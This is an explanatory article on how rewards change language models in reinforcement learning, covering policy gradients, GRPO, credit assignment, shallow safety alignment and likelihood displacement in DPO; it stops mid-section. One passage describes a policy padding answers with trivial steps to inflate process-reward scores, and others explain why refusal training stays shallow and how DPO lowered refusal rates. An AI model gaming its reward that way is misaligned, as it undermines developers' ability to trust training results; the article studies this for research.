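# Reward attribution in reinforcement learning: which parts of a model's knowledge a reward has changed

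## How a reward changes a language model

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its behaviour and adjusting the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers apply it to language models that have already learned to predict text, to improve their mathematics, programming or conduct in conversation. The score, called the reward, is easy to record. Reward attribution, the attempt to establish what the reward changed in the model, is much harder.

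Suppose a training program asks a language model for 17 × 24. The model writes that 17 × 20 = 340, that 17 × 4 = 78, and that the answer is 418. The second product should be 68 and the answer 408, so a checking program returns a reward of zero. The training program then makes the whole answer less likely by changing numbers inside the model that it also uses for other answers. Afterwards the model will probably write 418 less often, but nobody can tell from the reward whether it still breaks products into tens and units, whether it has become less sure that 17 × 20 is 340, or whether its answer to a question about the capital of Peru has changed.

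### The model as a policy

A language model is a formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given a prompt and the tokens (words or pieces of words) written so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The program that runs the model draws one of these tokens, appends it to the text and repeats. The reinforcement learning survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) treats the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. The policy, written π(y|x), is the rule that gives each possible output y its probability on prompt x. A rollout is one output sampled from the policy during training.

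The probability of an output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 give 0.36. Over thousands of tokens, the product becomes too small for a computer to store accurately, so training programs use its logarithm, which is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. In this example, the sum is −0.11 − 0.69 − 0.22 = −1.02. A log-probability is never above zero, and raising it makes the output more likely.

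In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from a second network trained on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from a program that checks the work, for example by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running tests on code. The RLVR reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, as *ExTra* (2026) notes. Both methods usually score the completed answer as a whole, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

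### The policy-gradient step

The common algorithms for this kind of training share one rule, the policy gradient. For a single rollout it reads:

Δθ = η · A · ∇log π(y|x)

Here θ stands for all the weights together and Δθ for the change that one training step makes to them. The learning rate η is a small positive number that scales the step. A is the advantage, which *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) defines as the reward minus a baseline, R(x,y) − b(x), where the baseline estimates the policy's average reward on the prompt x. The last term is the gradient of the log-probability of the output y. It has one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which that log-probability would change if that weight alone increased slightly.

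If the advantage is positive, weights with positive entries go up, weights with negative entries go down, and y becomes more likely. A negative advantage reverses these changes. For example, with a learning rate of 0.001, an advantage of −0.58 and an entry of 0.2, the weight falls by 0.000116.

The logarithm makes it possible to estimate the gradient from samples. Training aims to raise the expected reward, which is the sum of π(y|x)·R(x,y) over all possible outputs, and no computer can go through all of them. But ∇π equals π·∇log π, so the gradient of that sum is the average of R·∇log π over outputs drawn from the policy, and a handful of rollouts is enough to estimate that average. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) gives the practical step as η times the mean of A·∇log π over the sampled answers. Because probabilities add up to one, ∇log π averages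 to zero over the policy's own outputs, so subtracting the same baseline from every reward makes the step less noisy and does not change the expected step.

The reward enters this formula in one place, as one number. The gradient has one entry for each weight, so a model with eight billion weights has a gradient with eight billion entries. The reward multiplies every entry by the same factor, which can change their size or flip their signs, but it cannot adjust entries individually. Which weights change, and in what proportion to each other, depends on the current model and the tokens in the rollout. Lambert recalls that Williams, who introduced an early form of the rule under the name REINFORCE, called the gradient term the "characteristic eligibility" because it ties the scalar reward to the parameters that produced the action. A weight has a large entry when the output was sensitive to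 it, whether or not it contributed to the mistake. The weights behind the correct line about 17 × 20 also have entries, as do those behind the spacing and the equals signs.

### Four answers to one prompt

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the standard algorithm for RLVR, samples several rollouts on the same prompt and uses their mean reward, μ, as the baseline. The advantage of rollout i is (Rᵢ − μ)/σ, where Rᵢ is its reward and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

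Suppose the model attempts 17 × 24 four times and only the first attempt is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25. The squared deviations are 0.5625 once and 0.0625 three times, which average to 0.1875, so the standard deviation is σ = √0.1875 = 0.433. The correct attempt receives an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one receives (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The four advantages sum to zero, apart from rounding.

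Bay and Yearick (2026) derive a compact form of this arithmetic for right-or-wrong rewards in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. With k correct answers out of G, σ equals √(k(G−k))/G, and the group's combined gradient is σ times the difference found by subtracting the average gradient of the wrong rollouts from that of the correct ones. In the example, σ is 0.433. If all four attempts open with the same line, that line has the same gradient in each, and its contributions cancel because the advantages add up to zero. The cancellation is exact only if the training program weights long and short answers alike. If the correct attempt opens differently, nothing offsets the penalty on the wrong attempts' first line, even though that line is sound.

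The size of a penalty also depends on the company an answer keeps:

| Correct answers out of 4 | σ | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.433 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | – |

The penalty for the answer 418 is three times as large when the other three attempts are correct as when only one of them is. When all four are wrong, there is no penalty. Bay and Yearick calculated from the recorded success rates of 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset that 44 per cent of groups of eight would be all correct or all wrong, and so would teach the model nothing. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division by σ. The advantages in the example then become +0.75 and −0.25, and the factor in front of the difference drops from 0.433 to 0.1875. This changes the prompt's weight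 relative to other prompts, but not the direction of the step on this prompt.

GRPO simplifies an older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO usually trains a second network, the value network, to predict the eventual reward at each token, so tokens within one rollout can receive different advantages. Training programs commonly take one to four steps on the same batch of rollouts, which lets the policy drift from the one that generated them. Both algorithms limit this drift by clipping, which sets a token's gradient to zero once its probability has moved past a set margin in the desired direction. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) points out that the clipped rule reduces to the plain policy gradient on the first step, when the policy is still the one that generated the rollouts. Both algorithms can also penalise the KL divergence between the current policy and a frozen copy of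 the starting model, which measures how far the policy's probability distribution has moved from the copy's. Lambert reports that many recent reasoning runs omit this penalty.

### Training on answers the model did not write

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate given outputs. It raises log π(y|x) for each answer in a dataset, without scoring answers or marking any as bad. SFT and reinforcement learning can produce very different results on the same task. Lambert describes an experiment by Chu and colleagues (2025) in which models learned to follow a route through city streets using absolute directions, such as north and east, and were then tested with left and right. In the text-only version, accuracy per step on the left-and-right test started at 80.8 per cent, and rose to 91.8 per cent after reinforcement learning but fell to 1.3 per cent after SFT.

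Direct preference optimisation (DPO) stands much closer to reinforcement learning. It trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected output, without sampling new ones and without a separate reward model. For a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋, the step is proportional to

β · w · (∇log π(y₊|x) − ∇log π(y₋|x))

where β controls how closely the policy keeps to its starting point, and w lies between 0 and 1 and is large when the model currently ranks the pair the wrong way round. This is again a good answer's gradient minus a bad answer's gradient, the same shape as the GRPO step. DPO's inventors derived it from the same objective, a reward with a KL penalty. It is also cheaper and simpler to run, and many measurements of what a penalty does to a model come from it.

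Those measurements may not hold for PPO or GRPO, because these methods are on-policy, meaning that they train on outputs from the current model or a very recent version of it. A DPO dataset is fixed in advance, and its rejected answers may be ones the model would rarely write. According to Lambert, for the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the developers took the preferred answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model. Reinforcement learning would instead have penalised Olmo's and SmolLM's own wrong answers.

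There is some evidence that on-policy training changes a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, differently from DPO. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) found that after on-policy training with PPO or GRPO, the average intensity of activations rose consistently and their distribution became less concentrated in a few strong connections. After DPO, concentration also fell, but neither intensity nor a third measure, information complexity, rose consistently. The paper suggests that on-policy sampling causes the difference but does not prove it. *Control-Diverse Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) applied the three measures to four models trained by reinforcement learning. It found the changes in intensity and concentration on every task, but not the change in information complexity, which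 fell by more than 90 per cent on one programming benchmark in a model that had improved. The contrast between DPO and on-policy training therefore rests mainly on activation intensity.

A comparison of supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning supports the same conclusion. Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), whose work Lambert summarises, separately varied whether the training outputs came from the current policy and whether training also made bad outputs less likely. The source of the outputs accounted for the whole difference in generalisation, and training against bad outputs had no discernible effect.

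*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) counts DPO as a reinforcement learning algorithm and finds that it changes weights in a similar pattern to PPO and GRPO. The paper attributes this pattern mainly to training on data close to the policy's own distribution. A DPO run can meet that condition, for instance when SFT on the same data comes first. The distinction between on-policy and off-policy training is also not sharp in practice, since most PPO and GRPO runs train on answers from a slightly older version of the policy, and some versions of DPO sample new answers during training. A DPO result is decent evidence about reinforcement learning if the training answers resembled what the model would have written itself, which needs to be checked case by case.

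### Three questions of attribution

"What did this reward change?" can mean several things, and an answer in one sense does not supply the others.

Attribution may mean finding which tokens in the output earned the reward. In the multiplication example, the mistake is the 78, but GRPO gives every token in the rollout the same advantage. Zhang puts typical rollouts at about 500 tokens for school mathematics and 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition problems, while agents that browse the web or repair software routinely use 100,000 to 500,000. In a rollout that long, one wrong tool call on the third turn gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it. Researchers have proposed many methods for dividing the credit more finely, including an early one, the value network in PPO.

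Asking what a reward changed may mean asking which weights the update changed and what knowledge changed with them. Anyone who has the model from before and after training can find the changed weights by subtracting one set from the other, as Mukherjee and colleagues did for publicly released models. These differences don't show which facts or skills changed, because a single weight contributes to many of them.

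Attribution can also start from a behaviour and look for its cause. Suppose the finished model has stopped writing out partial products and makes more mistakes as a result, and we want to know which of the many thousands of training rollouts caused the change. Data attribution addresses this by estimating how the model would have turned out if a given sample had carried less weight or none. Even a perfect answer to the token question would not help much here, because finding the faulty 78 in one rollout doesn't show how much that rollout contributed to a habit that formed over the whole training run.

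### Stored knowledge

Determining whether a penalty destroyed a piece of knowledge requires a test for whether the model still has it. Stored knowledge is information in the weights that an investigator can detect in at least one of three ways: by prompting the model, by reading its internal activations, or by measuring how quickly it relearns what it seems to have lost. For the fact that 17 × 4 is 68, prompting means asking for the product in various wordings and recording the probability of the right answer. Reading activations usually means training a small classifier, called a probe, to recover the product from the network's intermediate values. A relearning test trains the model briefly on the missing fact and checks whether it learns faster than a model that never had it.

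These tests can disagree because they measure different things. Prompting measures what the policy tends to write, and training can make an answer improbable without breaking the mechanism that produces it. Lee and colleagues (2024) seem to have observed this. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) summarizes their work as showing that DPO bypassed an ability from pretraining but left it in place. A probe would find such an ability where a prompt does not. But probes can also give false positives, because they may detect information that the model doesn't use to produce its output, or compute the product themselves from traces of 17 and 4. Fast relearning may come from a remnant of the old fact, but a model that is good at arithmetic will learn any product quickly. A correct reply to a prompt doesn't prove that the original memory survived either, because the model may have added 17 four times.

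## Which tokens receive the blame

The mistake in the multiplication example is in one line, 17 × 4 = 78, but the policy-gradient step makes no attempt to find it. Because the log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, the step becomes

Δθ = η · A · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_L)

where L is the number of tokens and g_t is the gradient of the log-probability of token t, given everything before it. The advantage A stands outside the bracket and multiplies every term equally.

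If one of the other three attempts in the group was right, GRPO gives this answer an advantage of −0.58. That number multiplies the gradients of the correct line, 17 × 20 = 340, the faulty line, and the last line, which correctly adds 340 and 78 to get 418.

The same advantage produces a smaller push on a token that the model gave a higher probability. The model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token and converts the logits into probabilities. If the chosen token has probability p, its log-probability rises at a rate of 1 − p as its own logit rises, so the push on that logit is the advantage times 1 − p. With an advantage of −0.58, the push is −0.006 for a token with probability 0.99 and −0.23 for one with probability 0.6. A line made up of high-probability tokens therefore receives little of the penalty, whether the line is correct or wrong.

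### Why the average is right and a single update is not

Suppose the model solves 17 × 24 in 30 per cent of its attempts, but in 60 per cent of those that open with 17 × 20 = 340. For simplicity, let the advantage be the reward minus the average reward of 0.3, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The opening then receives +0.7 in six out of ten attempts that contain it, and −0.3 in the other four. The mean is 0.6 × 0.7 − 0.4 × 0.3 = +0.30, so over many attempts training makes the opening more likely, even though four in ten updates make it less likely.

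Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, proves the general version. The proof concerns a score for harmfulness, but it works for any score of a finished output. Let h_t be the score one would expect after seeing the first t tokens. The final score equals the expectation at the start plus all the later changes, h_t − h_{t−1}, one for each token. Now multiply this sum by the gradient of token t and average over the model's outputs:

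- The changes that earlier tokens caused are already fixed when the model draws token t. The gradient of token t averages to zero, so these products do too.
- The changes that later tokens will cause average to zero whatever token t is, because h_t already includes everything one could expect of them.
- Only the change that token t itself causes is left.

On average, then, each token receives credit for its own effect, although the training program never computes that effect. The proof averages over every output the model could write, but a training step uses only a few. Among rollouts with the correct opening, the reward has a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4) = 0.49, which is larger than the 0.30 effect that training has to detect. Reducing the standard error to 0.10 takes about 24 such rollouts.

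### Long answers and agents

As answers get longer, the effect of a typical step shrinks, but the noise in the reward does not. If a step raises the chance of success from 50 to 51 per cent, the reward's standard deviation is about 0.5, so 2,500 rollouts are needed to reduce the standard error to the size of the effect. Zhang counts 3 to 10 steps in a solution to a school mathematics problem and 20 to 100 in a hard competition problem. An agent repairing software on the SWE-bench test takes 20 to more than 100 turns, and each turn may contain many decisions.

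The survey says there is no universal multiplier for how much the noise grows with the number of turns, because the variance also depends on the baseline and on how the gradients of different actions are correlated. Earlier, it estimates that with a right-or-wrong reward, the signal-to-noise ratio per action is roughly 100 times worse with 100 turns than with one. That estimate is less reliable, because even where variance grows in proportion to the number of turns, 100 turns multiply the standard deviation by only ten.

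Some direct evidence of harm comes from RAGEN, a system for training agents. Zhang reports that its agents settled into repeating the same safe actions when their only feedback was one score per episode. RAGEN's developers attributed this to gradients too noisy to separate productive actions from redundant ones. This was one set of experiments, so it doesn't show that the same happens on all long tasks.

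### A learned value function

The oldest remedy is PPO's value network, also called a critic, which predicts the final reward at each step. The credit for a step is the change in that prediction across the step. PPO does this for each token, but this example uses whole lines because they are easier to follow. An accurate network would predict 0.3 from the prompt alone, 0.6 after the first line and 0 after the second.

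| Rule for assigning credit | 17 × 20 = 340 | 17 × 4 = 78 | Total: 418 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward minus average reward | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Accurate value network | +0.3 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Value network that misses the slip | +0.3 | 0 | −0.6 |

In the last row, the network still predicts 0.6 after reading 78, and its prediction drops sharply only when the reward arrives, so a correct addition receives the blame.

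PPO usually reduces this dependence on the network with a setting called λ, which runs from 0 to 1. At 0, the credit is the change across one step, as in the table. At 1, it is the final reward minus the prediction before the step, if the program does not discount later rewards. For the sound first line, that is 0 − 0.3 = −0.3, so the line is wrongly penalized again. Raising λ makes the credit less sensitive to the network's errors but more sensitive to noise in the outcome.

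A critic is another network to train, and Zhang calls an accurate one notoriously difficult to obtain because it must give reliable predictions over thousands of tokens. This difficulty motivated methods such as GRPO that do without a critic. Critics have worked better for agents, where they can score whole turns. AgentPRM trains such a critic for tool use, programming and web navigation. According to its developers, it needed about an eighth as many samples as a rival approach based on repeated continuations. SWEET-RL gives its critic the correct answer and the rest of the episode during training, while the agent gets only the information it would have in use.

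### Fresh continuations from intermediate steps

A training program can also measure the chance of success directly. It cuts the answer off after a given line, lets the current model finish it several times, and counts the correct results. Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) built VinePPO on this idea.

If 3 of 10 continuations succeed from the prompt alone, 6 of 10 after step one and 0 of 10 after step two, then step one has an advantage of 0.6 − 0.3 = +0.3 and step two has an advantage of 0 − 0.6 = −0.6. The failed continuations show that step two contains a mistake, so this procedure doesn't need to recognise the mistake in the text, as the value network does.

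Sampling continuations takes extra computation. Ten at each of 100 steps come to 1,000 extra answers for one rollout. Ten continuations also give a noisy estimate. If the model succeeds 10 per cent of the time after a given step, all ten will fail in 35 per cent of trials. Zhang reports that VinePPO beat its developers' own PPO baselines on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH.

The count also measures how often the current model succeeds from this point, not whether the step is correct. If the model corrected the 78 in 2 of 10 continuations, step two's advantage would be −0.4 instead of −0.6, although 17 × 4 = 78 would still be false.

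When an agent can edit files or send requests to websites, a fair comparison of its actions requires the training program to restore the files, the websites and any other hidden state, as well as the text. Zhang proves that comparisons from a restored state give an unbiased estimate of an action's effect if both branches then continue under the same conditions. Without restoration, even the sign of the effect can be unknowable. For example, suppose an agent always succeeds, using tool A in half of its episodes and tool B in the other half, depending on a condition that the log does not record. Tool A might have worked every time, while B would have failed wherever the agent chose A, or the reverse might be true. Both possibilities produce the same log, so no method that reads only the log can tell them apart.

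Some methods use fewer continuations. SPO takes measurements only at the boundaries between larger segments of an argument. GiGPO avoids extra sampling by finding points where several existing rollouts reached the same state and comparing what happened next. It reportedly outperforms GRPO in a simulated household and a simulated online shop. The method works only when rollouts pass through matching states, which is much more likely in a small simulated shop than in long free-form text.

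### Step-level reward models

Another approach does the sampling in advance. Math-Shepherd, an early example, samples continuations from each step of many solutions and labels a step correct if enough of its continuations reach the right answer. A network trained on these labels, called a process reward model, can then score the steps of new solutions without further sampling. In the running example, it should give 17 × 20 = 340 a high score and 17 × 4 = 78 a low one.

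Because the policy trains against these scores, it can learn to exploit them. Suppose the two steps score 0.9 and 0.1, for a sum of 1.0. If the policy adds five trivial restatements, each worth 0.9, the sum rises to 5.5 and the answer is still wrong. PURE, another method in Zhang's survey, therefore uses the lowest score among the remaining steps instead of the sum. Padding then gains nothing, since the minimum stays at 0.1. This still depends on the scoring model scoring the bad step correctly.

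Process reward models suit mathematics, where one can check a step when it appears. They suit search less well, because the value of a query depends on what it returns. Some methods instead use a language model to judge each step. CAPO uses the policy itself as the judge, so it may reward incorrect steps that the policy misjudges as correct.

Finer credit can also make training worse. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, argue that human preferences are judgments of whole answers, and that dividing the resulting noisy score among single tokens amplifies the noise. Their method replaces each sentence with variants, records how the reward changes, and uses those changes to divide the reward among the sentences and then among the tokens. They report steadier training with competitive results. But each sentence receives a positive fraction of the original reward, and the fractions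 sum to one, so a sound sentence in an answer with a negative reward still gets a penalty, though a smaller one.

### Hindsight and counterfactual credit

Hindsight methods estimate, after an episode ends, what would have happened if one step had been different. C3, a method for cooperating agents, replaces a turn with a default action and subtracts the estimated reward of the altered episode from the actual reward. HCAPO gives a language model the completed episode and has it generate alternatives for each turn.

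In the multiplication, the method might replace 78 with 68. The altered answer would be right, so the credit for the faulty step is 0 − 1 = −1. Sampled continuations gave −0.6 for the same step. Both figures are correct because the first compares the step with the right line, and the second compares it with what the model would typically have written there. Zhang therefore asks researchers to state the alternative they are using, since a credit figure has no definite meaning without it.

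These methods are attractive for agents because a call to a language model can replace a rerun of a web session or a software test. However, the language model is guessing what the environment would have done. Knowing the outcome also makes it more likely to confuse luck with skill. For example, if an agent queried the wrong database, the model can easily miss that this may have been the best choice given the information the agent had.

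The reported gains show that finer credit can help, but not which remedy works best. Zhang audited 42 papers on credit assignment and found that 40 compared their method with an episode-level baseline, but only 19 fully matched the model, data and computing budget. Only 10 repeated the training run to measure uncertainty. According to the survey, nobody has systematically tested whether a fixed budget is better spent on many rollouts with crude credit or on fewer rollouts with precise credit.

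### Why safety training concentrates on the first tokens

Training changes some positions in an answer more than others, even when the whole answer gets a single score. The best-known example is safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared models with and without safety training and found that they differed, as measured by KL divergence, mostly in the first few tokens of the answer. Making a model without safety training more likely to open with a simple refusal phrase made it about as safe as the safety-trained version.

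Young derives this pattern from the averaging argument. If the opening words settle whether an answer is harmful, no later word can change the expected score, so the average gradient at every later position is zero. The same applies to the last line of the multiplication. If no continuation recovers from the 78, the line that ends in 418 has an average credit of zero, although each update still raises or lowers its probability. When the early tokens don't completely settle the score, the gradient at a position is at most proportional to the square root of the variance in the score that the position explains. Young proves these results for one prompt at a time, assuming that the score is fixed and known, and does not measure gradients.

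Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation for SFT and DPO in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. They argue that the untrained model can already continue a refusal once it has begun, so it has little to learn from the later tokens. Mathematically, this is the 1 − p effect again. If the model gives each later token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its next-token probabilities stays below C√(2ε), where the constant C limits how strongly the weights affect the logits.

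The bound is useful only when ε is small. The same paper measured the probabilities on 256 harmful instructions with Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and found that they rose sharply after the first tokens but settled around 0.5. With ε = 0.5, the bound equals C, so it guarantees no reduction. The authors argue that 0.5 is high for open-ended text, where many wordings are possible, and that the measurement supports a softer version of their assumption. The measurement is reasonable evidence that later gradients are weaker, but it doesn't show that they vanish.

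Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, claim more broadly that next-token training inherently weakens the signal at later positions. For Llama 3.1 8B, they report that the KL divergence between the safety-trained and base models falls from about 1.8 at early positions to about 0.5 at late ones. These figures measure where the model's outputs changed, not how large the gradients were, and either of the other two explanations would predict the same decline.

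The training data may be part of the cause. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues truncated the answers in preference datasets at various points and trained reward models and DPO models on what remained. They conclude that the signal distinguishing preferred answers is often concentrated in the early tokens.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) provides the strongest evidence against a fixed bias toward early positions. It trained a model to write an assessment before making a decision. The trained and untrained versions diverged throughout the assessment, with the difference peaking near the decision and fading afterwards. This fits Young's account, in which the average update goes wherever the outcome is decided, better than it fits a general decay with position. By the same reasoning, a penalty for wrong arithmetic should fall mainly on the step that contains the error, wherever it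 occurs in the answer.

### From tokens to weights

Even if a method assigned credit perfectly, with +0.3 for the first line, −0.6 for the second and nothing for the last, the penalty would affect more than the second line. Some of the weights that made 78 likely after "17 × 4 =" also help produce 340 after "17 × 20 =", so the update affects both calculations.

Young works out a version of this problem in an appendix. When all positions share the same weights, a position whose own gradient is zero on average can still change, because updates for other positions alter weights that it uses. In the safety example, these incidental changes are unrelated to harm, so they don't affect the score, and training on the score can't correct them. Perfect token credit identifies the words to discourage, but which weights change, and which facts change with them, depends on how the network uses those weights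 elsewhere.

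## Where the probability of a penalised answer goes

A penalty lowers the probability of one answer. Because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, the other answers together must gain what the penalised answer loses. They rarely share the gain evenly, and some, even correct ones, can lose more probability than the penalised answer does. This can happen within a single prompt, before the update has any effect on other prompts.

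### A penalty on one of four answers

Suppose a prompt asks for a city in Peru and the model answers with a single token. It gives Lima a probability of 0.70, Cusco 0.20, Arequipa 0.09, and Quito, which is in Ecuador, 0.01. The model happens to answer Quito and receives a penalty.

The model turns its logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides the result by the total:

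p_v = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

The log-probability of the penalised answer y is therefore z_y − log Σ_u exp(z_u). Besides rising at the familiar rate of 1 − p_y with its own logit, it falls at a rate of p_v as the logit of a rival v rises. Written with one entry per answer, this gradient is e_y − p, where e_y has a 1 for the penalised answer and a 0 for every other, and p lists the current probabilities. A penalty moves the logits in the opposite direction:

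Δz = −η(e_y − p)

Here η combines the learning rate with the size of the penalty. The penalised logit falls by η(1 − p_y), and each rival's logit rises by η times the probability that the rival already has. With η = 1, which is far larger than a real step but makes the effect easy to see, the result is:

| Answer | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima | 0.70 | +0.70 | 0.803 |
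| Cusco | 0.20 | +0.20 | 0.139 |
| Arequipa | 0.09 | +0.09 | 0.056 |
| Quito | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.002 |

For Cusco, 0.20 × e^0.20 is 0.244. The same calculation for all four answers gives a total of 1.756, so Cusco's new probability is 0.244/1.756, or 0.139. Cusco's logit went up, but its probability went down because Lima's logit went up by more.

The penalty lowered Quito's probability by 0.008, or nearly four fifths, as intended. But it also lowered Cusco's by 0.061 and Arequipa's by 0.034, although both answers are correct. Lima gained all the probability that the other three lost. A second identical penalty would take Lima to 0.891, Cusco to 0.079 and Arequipa to 0.029.

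For a small step, a rival gains probability only if p_v is greater than Σp² − p_y, where Σp² is the sum of the squared probabilities. In the example, that threshold is 0.538 − 0.01 = 0.528, and only Lima's probability exceeds it. The threshold is high when one answer already has a high probability and the penalised answer has a low one.

Ren and Sutherland named this the squeezing effect, because pushing one answer down squeezes probability towards the answers that were already likely. Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), builds on their joint work and attributes the effect to improper use of gradient ascent, which trains a model to make an output less likely.

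### Why squeezing does not explain falling preferred answers

Several research groups had noticed that during DPO the probability of the preferred answer often falls along with that of the rejected one. DPO permits this because it only trains the model to widen the gap between the two. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. Ren and Sutherland had suggested that squeezing causes it, but Razin and colleagues prove that squeezing cannot cause it in the simple model Ren and Sutherland analysed.

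In that model, the network summarises the prompt as a list of numbers h, called the hidden state or hidden embedding. Each token v has its own list of numbers W_v, its output vector. The logit of v is the inner product ⟨W_v, h⟩, found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Training changes only the output vectors, not h.

In a DPO step, the penalty on the rejected token contributes −(e₋ − p) to the logits and the reward for the preferred token contributes +(e₊ − p). The two p terms cancel, so the change is proportional to e₊ − e₋. The preferred logit rises, the rejected logit falls and the others stay the same, so the preferred token must gain probability. If training prefers Cusco to Quito with the same step size as before, Cusco rises from 0.20 to 0.41, whereas penalising Quito alone lowered Cusco to 0.139.

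The proof covers paired updates on one prompt with one-token answers, so it doesn't rule out squeezing after a lone penalty or in longer answers. Two longer answers share the same preceding text only up to the first token where they differ. After that token, training penalises the rejected answer's tokens without rewarding a preferred token in the same context.

### How the preferred answer can still fall

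Real training also changes the hidden state h. The DPO step moves h in the direction W₊ − W₋, so the logit of any token v changes in proportion to ⟨W_v, W₊ − W₋⟩. A token can therefore gain probability because its output vector points in that direction, whatever the token means.

For example, let the output vectors be (1, 0) for Yes, (−1, 1) for No and (−2, 1) for Never, and train the model to prefer No to Never. The vector for No minus the vector for Never is (1, 0), which is also the vector for Yes. Moving the hidden state one unit in that direction changes the logits by +1 for Yes, −1 for No and −2 for Never. If the probabilities started at 0.15, 0.80 and 0.05, they end at about 0.58, 0.42 and 0.01. No is now further ahead of Never, as intended, but the model's most likely answer has become Yes.

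This example holds the output vectors fixed. Updating them too pushes the probability of No back up, so displacement happens only if the effect through the hidden state is stronger. According to the theory, this is more likely when the preferred and rejected tokens have similar output vectors, or when the output vectors of other likely tokens point in the direction of the difference between those two vectors.

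To test whether this happens in real models, Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Preferred token's probability | Notable tokens that gained |
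|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other spellings of yes |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yeah, yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

The largest fall, from 0.99 to 0.03, was harmless because the probability went to versions of "yes" with different capitalisation or a leading space, so the model still agreed. The falls did damage when the preferred and rejected tokens meant nearly the same thing. The researchers saw similar results without the initial fine-tuning and with IPO, a variant of DPO. A single prompt and a single token were enough to cause a fall, which counts against earlier explanations that blamed limited model capacity or conflicts between many training samples.

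Longer answers have a hidden state at every token. For these, Razin and colleagues derived the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score. Add up the hidden states along the preferred answer to get H₊, and those along the rejected answer to get H₋. The score is

CHES = ⟨H₊, H₋⟩ − ‖H₊‖²

where ‖H₊‖² is the inner product of H₊ with itself. A high score means that the model represents the two answers similarly, and it predicts a larger fall. In a test on the UltraFeedback preference dataset, the researchers trained models on groups of 512 samples taken from five levels of the score. The ranking by score matched the ranking by displacement in every model. Neither the number of edits that separate the two texts nor the similarity of their final hidden states predicted it. The derivation treats every hidden state as if training could move it freely, which no real network allows, so this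 test is better support for the score than the theory alone.

### A model trained to refuse that refused less

Safety training produces many pairs of similar answers. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most harmful requests and tried to make them refuse more. For each request, they sampled two answers from the model and marked a refusal as better than a compliant answer. When both answers refused or both complied, a reward model chose the better one. Both answers were refusals for more than 70 per cent of requests, so DPO penalised one refusal in favour of another.

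Refusals on the training requests fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent in Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They fell by similar amounts on held-out requests. Nothing in the training data rewarded helpfulness, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness cannot explain the change. The models generated the training answers themselves, which removes one common reason to doubt that a DPO result applies to reinforcement learning. But the dataset stayed fixed, so the answers became less typical of each model as it changed. The researchers don't claim that displacement is always harmful, and they point out that DPO has improved many models.

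### The same problem in GRPO

GRPO generates fresh answers throughout training, but its penalties for wrong answers can still suppress the probability of correct ones. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*. They sampled eight answers per mathematics problem and kept the problems that had both correct and wrong answers. For each one, they made a single GRPO update, recorded the change in the correct answers' average log-probability, and restored the original weights before the next problem. In a second version of the experiment, they set every negative advantage to zero so that only correct answers affected the update.

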